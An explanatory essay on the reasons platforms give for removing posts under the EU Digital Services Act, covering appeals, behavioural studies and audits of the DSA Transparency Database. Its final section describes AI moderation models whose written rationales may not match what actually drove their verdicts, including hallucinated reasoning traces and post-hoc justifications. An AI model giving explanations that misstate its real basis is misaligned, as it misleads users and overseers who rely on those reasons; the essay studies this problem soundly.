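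By August 2025, the end of the period covered by the centre's first report, YouTube had sent the centre no content, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News that the company withheld content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, and that it would hand over user data only under an agreement that protected privacy and met EU data protection law. YouTube added that creators could still challenge removals through its own appeals system.

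The objection has some force, since a deleted video can contain personal data about people who never asked for a review. But the uploader had asked for one, and without the video her right to an independent review was worth little. YouTube and the centre have since made a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent the first pieces of content, so privacy law evidently did not prohibit all sharing. They still disagree about comments, which YouTube says fall outside the DSA.

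Even when an out-of-court body decides a dispute on the merits, the platform may not implement the decision. Google reported that it had implemented none of the out-of-court decisions against it in the first half of 2025, including 12 about YouTube. Eder and colleagues found that the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of disputes at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Better reasons for the original removal would not help a user whose platform disregards the result of her appeal.

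### What the user can add

In some cases a user needs a second review more than a detailed reason, because the reviewer can find the mistake without the user's help. In December 2025 a Czech photographer appealed to the centre after Facebook removed an artistic nude. Anyone who looked at the photo could see that both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. Facebook restored the photo in March 2026.

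A reason is more useful when the right decision depends on facts that aren't in the post. The platform may not know that the nurse works at an addiction clinic, or that her readers are former patients and their families. She can supply those facts, but she has to know that they matter. She can learn this from a notice that the platform "did not classify your post as medical discussion", and can then add the facts to her appeal if the form has room.

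The European Commission's preliminary view was that Meta's appeal forms lacked room for users to explain their case. Ireland's media regulator had referred dozens of user complaints to the investigation, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta has since committed to add a text box and attachments, which would make it possible to compare appeals on Facebook and Instagram before and after the change. The comparison would test whether letting users explain their case helps, but not whether giving them better reasons does, because the commitments don't change Meta's notices.

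User Rights, a dispute body, forwards the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a dispute and invites it to reconsider. Eder and colleagues report that platforms corrected their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. At CEAH, another dispute body, they did so in 16 of 165 cases. The explanations may have persuaded the platforms, but they were also reviewing their decisions again with an outside body watching, and the figures don't separate these effects. The rate at User Rights ranged from more than half of cases for one platform to about 2% for another. Differences that large suggest that a platform's willingness to reconsider matters at least as much as how well users argue.

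The published totals cannot show whether specific reasons improve appeals. Google, for example, breaks complaints down by outcome and by whether the user objected to a restriction or to a refusal to remove something, but not by the content of the original notice. In a good test, a platform would randomly send either a general or a specific notice to users whose content was removed under a single rule, and give them all the same appeal form. Independent reviewers who did not know which notice a user had received would then judge all the removals, including those that nobody appealed.

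Such a test should measure the share of wrongful removals that the platform corrects. The reversal rate could mislead, because a clear reason may also persuade people that they have no case. Suppose 100 people appeal after a vague notice and the platform reverses 40 decisions. If a specific notice convinces 20 of the other 60 not to appeal, the platform reverses 40 out of 80, and the rate rises from 40% to 50% even though the platform corrects no more mistakes. Fewer hopeless appeals would still save everyone time. Eder and colleagues similarly argue that a well-reasoned out-of-court decision against a user may spare her an expensive lawsuit that she would probably lose.

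### Unfounded complaints

Free appeals attract some people who repeatedly file without a case. Article 23 of the DSA provides for platforms to suspend users who repeatedly submit manifestly unfounded complaints. It also covers people who repeatedly post manifestly illegal content or send manifestly unfounded reports about others.

According to Maynard, the largest platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025 and 438 for unfounded reports. YouTube made 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints. Maynard concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports.

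YouTube's figure of 1.5 million suspensions is weak evidence of mass abuse, partly because it may not be a count of people. Six months earlier, Google reported that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain. For advertising on YouTube, the same report counted 114,362 suspended appeals rather than suspended users, and YouTube may have carried that method into the new template. Even if YouTube had suspended 1.5 million people, and they had filed all 7 million complaints it reported, they would have averaged fewer than five each, which is not many for persistent abusers.

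Some limit on appeals is reasonable, since a spammer who contests every removal automatically can delay honest users' appeals. But vague notices make it harder to tell a spammer from a confused user. If the nurse doesn't know what the platform objected to, she may send the same protest after each removal, and software could wrongly flag her persistence as abuse. Google closes the complaints of users it has flagged for misuse without assessing them, so a wrongly flagged user can't use a complaint to correct the next mistake. Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users for unfounded complaints in the same six months that it reversed most of the decisions users appealed.

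Google Maps and Google Play do not allow repeat complaints, so they don't need suspensions. This limit also makes the original reason more important, because a user who receives a vague notice has to use her only appeal to guess what she did wrong.

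## Whether reasons help people follow the rules

A reason can be useful even to someone who never appeals. Many supporters of disclosure believe that most people who break a platform's rules do so by mistake, because they haven't read the rules or have misjudged what they allow. If the platform names the rule and the offending passage, these people can avoid repeating the mistake.

The claim that disclosure enables evasion also starts with a person learning why a post came down and changing the next one. The nurse might leave out her microgram figures and tell readers to ask a clinic about doses. A dealer might replace "fentanyl" with a slang term and go on selling. The platform would remove fewer posts in both cases.

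### How many violations are mistakes

Most of the research is about Reddit, where volunteers moderate more than a million forums, called subreddits, each with its own rules. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) wrote to a random sample of users within hours of a removal and analysed 907 replies. They found that 37% did not understand why their post had been removed, 29% expressed frustration, and 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. Users who had read the subreddit's rules or received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to expect to post there again.

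The 37% can't be read as the share of violations that are mistakes, because most subreddits did not tell people when their posts were removed. Even a deliberate rule-breaker might not have known which post or rule was at issue. Only 8.2% of the people contacted submitted the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also recorded what people expected to do, without checking whether they did it.

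The reasons moderators give are better evidence that many violations are innocent. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit moderators posted from 2021 through 2025. By their count, about half concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of "karma", the score a user earns from other people's votes. Another 17% concerned formatting, and only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content.

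People probably break rules about formatting and karma by accident, but those rules have little in common with a ban on selling drugs. Some of these violations also stop on their own. A user whose account was too new to post in March may be able to post in May, whether or not anyone explained the rule to her.

### What Reddit users did after an explanation

Supporters of explanations have most reason to cite *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), which used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to model how removal explanations related to what users did next. It found that explanations reduced the odds of future removals, and that those from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The second result matters for large platforms, which could not have a person write each notice.

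However, Jhaver and two other colleagues noted in a later paper that users who received explanations also posted less afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from people giving up rather than learning. Moderators also chose which removals to explain. If they more often gave explanations to newcomers who seemed sincere, those newcomers might have improved anyway.

Shan and Qiu found in *Balancing Acts* that removing users' posts significantly reduced later violations, and that those users' later posts earned more upvotes. They analysed more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits, and both effects were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines, according to Alsup (2026) in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*. Alsup does not give the size of the effects. The upvotes are useful evidence because users who had only learned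 to evade a filter would have no obvious reason to become more popular, although a subreddit's members may also upvote posts that break its rules.

Alsup also reports that users seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found less evidence of this. They studied r/AskReddit and r/science, two of the largest subreddits, where moderators post explanations publicly under the removed item. They matched users who had commented in such a thread with similar users who had not, and compared the two groups over the next six months. The bystanders posted more, but moderators removed their posts at the same rate as before. Some bystanders may not have read the explanation, since they could have left the thread before it appeared.

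In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They found that deleting a comment made its author less likely to immediately break the rules again, but found no evidence that it improved behaviour in other ways.

### Long messages and serious violations

Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses to a removal into three types. A user "self-censored" if her posting fell unusually sharply, and "resisted" if moderators removed an unusually large share of her later posts. They gave each user a probability for both and derived a third from them:

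P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

The average probability of compliance was 0.878 after a formatting violation and 0.765 after harmful or illegal content. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, nearly five times as strongly for harmful content as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification makes the intervention feel weightier and provokes defiance. They recommend short, friendly messages for serious violations and step-by-step reasoning for procedural ones.

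This result is weaker evidence against giving reasons than it first appears. Messages that explained causes were associated with less resistance overall, so the problem may be length and formality rather than the reason itself. A case reason can be short, since the nurse needs only the rule, the sentence that broke it and a way to reply. Moderators may also write more to people who have behaved worse, and those people would be more likely to offend again whatever the message said. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

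They also compared three kinds of sender: bots, individual moderators, and the "modteam" accounts that a subreddit's moderators share. Compared with messages from bots, the average probability of self-censorship was 0.072 higher after messages from individuals and 0.085 higher after messages from shared accounts. Bots handled most of the minor account problems, but the gap between bots and the other senders appeared for every type of violation and was wider for serious ones.

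Impersonal notices therefore do not generally drive people away, since a bot is as impersonal as a sender can be. Zhou and colleagues think that users take a bot's message as routine enforcement, but that a nameless group seems to be judging them and gives them nobody to appeal to. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not ask users. If it is right, a platform would do better to say that software made the decision than to sign its notices "the Safety Team".

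### From volunteer forums to commercial platforms

Members of a subreddit often share an interest and want to stay, and a user who dislikes its rules can take the same post to another subreddit. On Facebook, one set of company rules covers everyone, including people who are there to make money. An explanation won't make a dealer want to be a good member of the community.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) provides the closest evidence from a large commercial platform. The three researchers, one of whom (Cheng) worked at Meta, analysed 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted those above a higher threshold and sent their authors a warning. The researchers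 compared comments just above and just below a threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Such comments are much like each other, so a difference in what happened next is probably due to Facebook's action.

After Facebook deleted a comment, its author posted less and broke the rules less. Their posting gradually recovered, but the reduction in rule-breaking lasted longer, which suggests that it was not just a result of posting less. Hiding a comment, which Facebook did without notifying the author, had no significant effect.

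Deletion and warning always came together, so the benefit can't be credited to the warning alone. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other participants, who received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had disappeared. Some of the benefit evidently came from removing a provocation. The researchers also counted a violation only if Facebook hid or deleted the comment. An author who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would therefore appear to be following the rules.

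In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names, with 100,000 users in each trial. In the second, Nextdoor's filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% but did not change how much offensive content people wrote. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the filter, like Facebook's hiding, failed to change behaviour because users did not know the platform had acted.

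Their trials do not test this directly. Nextdoor randomised whose feeds it filtered, not whose posts it hid. The results therefore show that people who see less abuse do not write less of it, but they provide little evidence of how authors respond when their own posts are hidden without notice. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that nobody has yet tested versions of the filter that notify people.

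They also describe an earlier randomised trial that Katsaros and two colleagues ran on Twitter. When Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it, they sent fewer such replies and wrote fewer offensive tweets later. This is stronger causal evidence than the Reddit studies provide, and it supports reaching people before they post. Such a prompt would have let the nurse fix her draft, but it would also let a dealer test a draft without risking his account.

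An experiment in *The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) was less encouraging. Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half to Twitter for hateful conduct. Over the next three weeks, the users he had reported were about as active, and about as likely to post hateful tweets, as those he had not. He concluded that moderating content does not necessarily change how users behave.

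People who use slurs may well know what they are doing, in which case an explanation would teach them nothing. The experiment also could hardly have detected a change, because reporting raised the chance of removal by only 1.4 percentage points, or roughly 40 extra removals among 3,000 reported tweets. Even if the users behind all 40 had reformed completely, the group average would barely have changed. Twitter also imposed some penalties that Jiménez-Durán could not observe, such as temporary locks. He randomised reports rather than explanations, so his result is not evidence that explanations fail.

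### Companies' figures on repeat violations

A platform can count how many people break its rules again after a first warning or a short lesson on its policies. Companies have an interest in publishing such figures, and Grüning and Katsaros complain that most public evidence on moderation tools consists of corporate blog posts and press interviews that give few experimental details.

The share of people who follow the rules after a policy lesson means little without a comparison. Suppose a company announces that 80% of the people who took its lesson did not break the rules again within 60 days. If the same was true of 78% of similar people who received only a bare notice, the lesson helped two people in a hundred. A high figure is likely anyway, because most people rarely break the rules. In the data that Zhou and colleagues collected, the typical user's estimated probability of resistance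 was close to zero, regardless of who sent the message.

The choice of whom to count can inflate the result further. If the lesson is voluntary, the people who finish it are probably those who most want to keep their accounts. Someone who leaves the platform counts as a success, and so does a dealer who abandons the account and opens another. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, Guo and Caine (2025) found that content from throwaway accounts was more likely to break the rules than content from ordinary ones. Tracking accounts rather than people could miss much of this conduct.

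A company could make its figures much more useful by withholding the lesson from a random group of first-time violators and publishing the results for both groups. The company could also often tell when a person returned under another name, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

### Compliance, silence and evasion

Even with a comparison group, a fall in detected violations can mean that people followed the rules, stopped posting or learned to avoid detection. In each hypothetical case below, the platform starts giving a group of users specific reasons, and the number of violations it catches falls by half.

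| | Posts | Actual violations | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 500 | 400 |
| After, if users comply | 10,000 | 250 | 200 |
| After, if users fall silent | 5,000 | 250 | 200 |
| After, if users evade | 10,000 | 500 | 200 |

In this example, dividing the violations caught by the number of posts distinguishes silence from the other two responses, because the rate stays at 4% under silence but falls to 2% under either compliance or evasion. The platform's own records therefore cannot distinguish compliance from evasion. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it counts a user who keeps posting and never gets caught as compliant.

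To separate them, researchers would need to look at posts the platform left up. The experiment proposed earlier for appeals, which randomly assigns general or specific notices, could follow users for several months after the removal. Reviewers would read a sample of everything each user posted later and judge whether its meaning broke the rules, including any slang and text inside images. Because violations are rare, researchers would need to oversample suspicious posts, for instance by using a second classifier that the platform did not use for enforcement. If the platform caught fewer violations but the reviewers found as many as before, users had learned to evade detection.

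Researchers would also have to find out which users had stopped posting. If a dealer stops, the rule has worked, but if the nurse stops, her former patients lose a warning. The platform would need to link replacement accounts to the original user, so that a dealer who had switched accounts did not count as one who had quit. It should also assign the same type of notice to everyone in a connected group of accounts. Otherwise dealers who received specific notices could share them with dealers who received general ones, both groups would learn to evade, and researchers would see no difference between them.

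## Whether published reasons let outsiders check the platforms

The nurse can contest the removal of her own post, but if the same classifier has taken down hundreds of other overdose warnings, someone outside the platform has to notice the pattern and get the company to respond. Supporters of disclosure expect published reasons to make this possible.

### Transparency and accountability

A platform is accountable for its moderation if someone outside it can learn what it decided, judge the decision against a standard, and impose a consequence. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency supplies only the information. A company could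 publish a record of every removal and still not be accountable if readers could not tell the wrongful removals from the justified ones or could not make the company correct them.

The Oversight Board could do all of this in the ayahuasca case, because it could examine the post and order Meta to restore it. Outsiders can also divide the work. A researcher can take her findings to a regulator that has the power to fine the platform, but she first needs enough information to judge whether the platform did anything wrong.

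### What platforms file

Article 24(5) of the DSA requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The largest platforms began filing in September 2023, and the others had to start in February 2024. In September 2026, the database's front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

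Each statement is a form, in which Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues counted 33 fields about the decision (*Automated Transparency*, 2024). Of these, 23 offered a fixed list of values and 10 took free text. A platform must state the type of content, the category of violation, whether the content was illegal or only against its terms, and whether software detected it and made the decision, but it may leave out the language of the post. The only required free-text field is for the facts and circumstances of the decision, and it holds up to 5,000 characters. The form has no field for how the user can appeal, although the notice sent to the user must explain this.

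The database does not include the post or a link to it. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen's suggestion that platforms could have filed web addresses or other identifiers where possible. A link to a deleted post would not work unless the platform kept a copy, and it could expose the author. Linking is easier when the post stays up. The social network Bluesky, for example, publishes moderation labels that refer to specific posts, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines which harms the network's labelling service deals with.

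### An entry for the nurse's post

If the nurse's platform filed a statement of ordinary quality, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Content removed |
| Type of content | Text |
| Language | Left blank |
| Date posted and date restricted | 4 May and 4 May |
| Territory | All EU countries |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms |
| Category | Scope of platform service |
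| Rule | Restricted goods and services |
| Facts | "This content violates our terms." |
| Source | Platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully automated |

A researcher would learn that software removed a text post under a drug rule on the day its author wrote it. She could count similar entries to compare this platform with others or notice a sudden change. If the platform usually filed 2,000 such entries a day and filed 20,000 on 4 May, she would have good reason to ask what had happened, but she could not tell whether dealers had posted much more than usual or a new version of the classifier had started removing advice from clinics.

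The researcher would not learn that the post was a warning, that a nurse wrote it, or which words the platform took for instructions. If the platform removed a dealer's price list on the same day, the two entries could be identical except for their reference numbers. The form also has no field for the result of an appeal, so she can count removals but can't tell how many were mistakes.

If the platform had stated in the facts field that it read the amounts of fentanyl as instructions, as in the compliant notice, the researcher could search for other posts removed because they mentioned a dose. She would still need access to the posts to see which were warnings.

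### What the audits found

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that 16 large platforms and shops filed over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of them, put the same paragraph in the facts field 99.5% of the time. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only one sentence in that field, saying it had acted on its own initiative. For every violation of its terms of service, Facebook cited section 3.2. If Facebook had removed the nurse's post, a researcher could not even have learned from the cited rule that the removal had to do with drugs.

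Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions in this sample on their own terms rather than on the law. Outsiders must therefore usually judge a removal by the company's own rules, which makes it more important to know exactly which rule the company applied.

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) tested the filings without seeing any posts. They took all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports, which the DSA also requires. Facebook reported that it had automatically removed 46.7 million items in about five months of 2023, or 94% of its removals. But Meta described no decision in its Facebook or Instagram filings as fully automated. TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction. It reported that software alone had made 45% of its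 removals, but the share in the database was 95%.

Some of these contradictions may come from different readings of the form. Trujillo and his co-authors suspect that Meta chose "partially automated" because its staff check the software's accuracy. They propose counting a decision as fully automated whenever no person was directly involved in detecting or deciding on that particular item. Different readings do not as easily explain why none of the eight platforms reported restricting payments, even though YouTube regularly limits what creators can earn from advertising.

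Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million statements that the same eight platforms filed over four months. They found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, and that automated decisions tended to be faster. Decisions TikTok applied only in France, where it relied more on people to detect violations, took a median of more than 30 days. Outsiders could hardly have made such comparisons before the database existed. But none of the eight platforms reported the language of the posts, so Papaevangelou and Votta could not tell whether speakers of some languages fared worse than others.

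When the Commission introduced the common template for transparency reports in July 2025, it adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues tested the result in their 2026 evaluation, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The database and the reports should contain about the same number of actions that a platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
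|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertising | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook and Instagram reported close to the number of actions they filed in the database, but YouTube reported about 175 times as many as it filed. A researcher who used the database to study YouTube's removals of ordinary videos and comments would miss nearly all of them. Trujillo and colleagues found that the database was generally less complete and less consistent than the companies' reports, and they suspect that companies prepare the two separately.

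The reports also contain puzzling figures. YouTube gave the recall of its automated moderation, meaning the share of actual violations that the system catches, as 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertising. Taken literally, the first figure means the system misses almost all violations in user content. YouTube more likely calculated it in an unusual way, but researchers cannot require the company to explain. They therefore lack the power to ask questions, which Bovens includes in his definition.

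### X's claim to moderate by hand

X filed 466,400 statements in the first 100 days and declared in all of them that it had used no automation, either to detect the content or to decide what to do about it. Its transparency report for 54 days in the late summer and autumn of 2023 listed 56,000 actions against content, 36.5% of them automated, and 2 million against accounts, 74.3% of them automated, for a total of about 1.5 million automated actions. In the same report, X explained that machine-learning models flagged content and that it sometimes acted on their output without human review.

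Other details in X's filings were also hard to believe. X labelled the content as synthetic media, a category for material such as AI-generated images, in 99.8% of them. It also dated every decision to the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and his co-authors considered very implausible without any automation.

The difference in totals may be partly legitimate, because about 95% of X's actions against accounts concerned manipulation and spam, and the DSA does not require a statement of reasons for some kinds of spam. X also filed statements only about content it classed as illegal, and people may have handled more of those cases. But if that is why its statements show no automation, X left out the moderation it carried out under its own terms, which makes up nearly all of what most other platforms file. Whether X mislabelled its decisions or omitted most of them, anyone relying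 on the database alone would have concluded that people did all its moderation.

This is good evidence both that publication can expose a problem and that outsiders should not trust a filing merely because the law requires it. X had made both claims itself, and several groups of researchers spotted the contradiction within months, without access to its systems. Papaevangelou and Votta credit the database with revealing it. But the researchers caught X because a second document covered the same subject, and there is usually no second document for an individual removal such as the nurse's.

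Exposure did not lead X to file better statements. In the second half of 2025 it filed about 220,000, again almost all about synthetic media and almost all marked as manual. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's statements 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest possible score. They gave its transparency reports 4.67, which tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the highest.

### Generic reasons and comparable fields

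Critics argue that requiring companies to file millions of statements produces paperwork instead of explanations, because a company can attach the same vague sentence to every statement and say that it has complied. Kaushal and colleagues warn that platforms can use the database strategically to show compliance even when their practices are inadequate, which Papaevangelou and Votta call "performative compliance".

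The fixed fields can be just as vague. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, from ITIF, an American technology think tank generally critical of EU regulation, examined 57.4 million decisions from 31 July 2024. Nearly 90% were in the category "scope of platform service", which covers subjects as different as nudity, forbidden goods and posts in an unsupported language. ITIF recommended abolishing the category. By September 2026 the most common category was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is hardly more informative.

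Every statement in the database must specify whether the platform acted under the law or under its own terms, so ITIF's further complaint that the database does not show this is mistaken. However, LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content that breaks both the law and their rules as a violation of their rules. A separate field lets platforms add that the content was also illegal, but Snapchat was the only one of the eight platforms to use it systematically in late 2025. This undermines one of the database's official purposes, to help monitor the spread of illegal content. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, judged the database against that purpose and two others, transparency and scrutiny of moderation decisions, and concluded that it falls short.

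Defenders can reply that nobody could read 3.8 billion explanations, but a computer can quickly compare standard fields. The audits support this. Researchers found the contradictions at X and Meta by counting the values in fixed fields, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci did not use the free text because they considered it uninformative for their questions. Standard fields work well for measuring how much a platform removes, how quickly, and with how much automation, if platforms understand the fields in the same way.

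This justifies having standard fields, but it doesn't justify leaving facts out of the free text, because a platform can complete both. In the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied, AliExpress gave specific explanations for more than 173,000 items it had classed as illegal. Some filings told sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name, or that a product looked too much like another company's. Most of the text was in Chinese, which limits its use to European researchers, but it shows that a platform can give specific reasons in large numbers.

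Better software could help readers with the vague statements too. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes research that used language models to match TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses of its policies. That could help a reader work out which rule TikTok probably applied, but it could not recover facts that TikTok never filed, such as which sentence of a post broke the rule.

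Other improvements would require changes to the form. Proposals in the 2025 audit would make the detailed category of violation mandatory and let platforms say whether they had acted against a post or an account. Meta, for instance, had to file its account suspensions under the content type "other". In 2026, Trujillo and colleagues again supported earlier proposals of this kind, because the Commission's changes had mostly aligned the two sets of categories without solving these problems. They also want software to block companies from publishing transparency reports that don't follow the template.

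### Enforcement and policy changes

The clearest policy change so far is the common reporting template. According to Trujillo and colleagues, the Commission introduced it in response to weaknesses that earlier studies found. So research on published reasons changed how platforms must report their moderation, but this is not evidence that any platform changed what it removes.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte tried to use database entries as evidence of a breach in its complaint about YouTube. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its content moderation, and Papaevangelou and Votta suggested that it might use the contradiction about automation in those proceedings. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not its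 statements of reasons.

Later cases have dealt largely with what platforms failed to remove. In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for not adequately policing the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). Its preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026 concerned how the company assessed and reduced the risk of scam advertising. Statements of reasons are of limited use in such cases because platforms don't file them for posts they leave up. AliExpress had given unusually specific reasons for its removals in 2023, so a company can explain its removals well without adequately supervising the rest of its site.

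Regulators can check the filings more thoroughly than the public can. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing the database with the platforms' transparency reports and internal data. Researchers already compare it with the reports, and the Commission can legally demand the internal data. Its staff could draw a random sample of posts removed under the drug rule on the nurse's platform, obtain the originals, and count how many were warnings about overdoses.

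## Whether an AI system's stated reason is its real reason

If regulators obtained the nurse's original post, they could judge whether it broke the drug rule but could not tell why the software had removed it. They could learn that from the platform's notice only if the stated reason was the real one.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) contrasts it with plausibility, which is whether an explanation convinces its readers. Correctness concerns the decision itself, so a removal is correct if the post broke the rule.

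Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness can each be missing while the other two are present. Suppose a platform removes a dealer's advertisement and cites the prices in it, but the classifier had reacted to a photo of pills. The removal is correct and the reason is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the platform removes another advertisement because it has a snowflake emoji next to a number, and says so in the notice. The removal is correct and the reason is faithful, but a reader who doesn't know that the snowflake stands for cocaine will find it absurd. Finally, the platform might remove the nurse's post because it contains amounts in micrograms, and tell her so. That reason is faithful and plausible, but the decision is wrong if the rule allows medical discussion.

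The obvious way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to change the feature the notice cites and see whether the decision changes. If the software would still have removed the nurse's post without the figures, the figures were probably not the reason.

### Three ways to produce a rationale

In the simplest design, a classifier scores the post and the platform attaches a prewritten sentence for the category that scored highest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns only from labelled examples. A template such as "your post gives instructions for using drugs" therefore identifies only the category, and nobody has checked whether instructions in the post raised the score.

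Some newer systems do receive the policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a guardrail, which is a model that checks content against safety rules. It reads a numbered list of rules and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", with the numbers of any rules broken. A template built on that output would accurately report which rule the model selected, but it would leave out the facts of the post.

In the second design, a language model writes the explanation after the decision has been made, so the explanation can't affect the decision. The model receives the post and the verdict and writes reasons that fit the verdict. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this set-up deliberately, with prompts that stated a fixed decision and asked only for a justification.

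*RealGuard* (2026) illustrates the risk. Its guardrail reasons in internal vectors instead of words, and a separate "audit decoder" writes the rationale. In one failure, the guardrail wrongly labelled a chatbot's answer harmless, and the decoder wrote that the answer contained no harmful content. An auditor who read only the rationale would have noticed nothing wrong. In one of the paper's tests, another model works out the label from the rationale and can check the rationale against the conversation. This can expose a rationale that contradicts the conversation, but not one that cites true facts that played no part in the verdict.

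In the third design, a reasoning model reads the policy and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two such models that anyone can download. The nurse's platform could give the model its drug rule, including the note on medical merits, and the model would write out its reasoning about whether the note covered her post. This reasoning can influence the verdict because it comes first, but it may not do so. *AdaGuard* (2026) lists other guardrails that accept a written policy, including DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard.

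### What OpenAI says about its model's reasoning

OpenAI presents gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning as a way for developers to understand how the model reaches its decisions. On the download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI says this makes debugging easier and increases trust in the results. It also says the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners and should not be shown to general users.

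OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the models' written reasoning, partly so that it could learn from that text. The disadvantage is that the reasoning "can contain hallucinated content", including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. A reasoning trace for the nurse's post might therefore cite a ban on naming drugs when the platform's policy contains no such ban. OpenAI trained the models' internal forerunner, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. This encourages correct verdicts but does not check whether the reasoning led to them.

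The verdicts are often wrong too, at least on a hard test. When OpenAI gave the models several policies at once, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 46.3% of inputs correctly under every policy, and Safety Reasoner labelled 52.2% correctly. An input with even one wrong label counted as a failure, so these figures understate accuracy under a single policy.

Reasoning models are also too slow and expensive to run on all content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to select content, then has Safety Reasoner review it. Safety Reasoner's trace cannot show why a classifier selected a post. If a classifier selected posts from clinics far more often than posts from other accounts, every trace could be faithful without any of them showing the imbalance.

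### Experiments on moderation models

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, tested whether the words a model quotes as evidence of hate speech actually affect its judgement. Seven language models classified posts from six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean and explained their verdicts. Hu and Lee then blanked out the quoted words and measured how much the estimated probability of hate speech changed. For posts that a model had called hateful, they defined quotation faithfulness as:

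QF = |p(original) − p(masked)|

Suppose the nurse's post scores 0.91 for drug instructions and the notice quotes her fentanyl figures. If the score drops to 0.25 when the figures are removed, QF is 0.66 and the figures clearly mattered. If it only drops to 0.88, QF is 0.03 and something else produced most of the score. Hu and Lee used 0.3 as their threshold for a meaningful effect.

On posts with explicit hate, almost all the models stated a clear verdict, but only some gave rationales that fitted the policy and quoted words that had affected the prediction. GPT-4o did best. Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant words even though their accuracy was competitive, so a model's accuracy is not good evidence that its stated reasons are faithful. All seven models are now old, so their failure rates may not apply to current ones.

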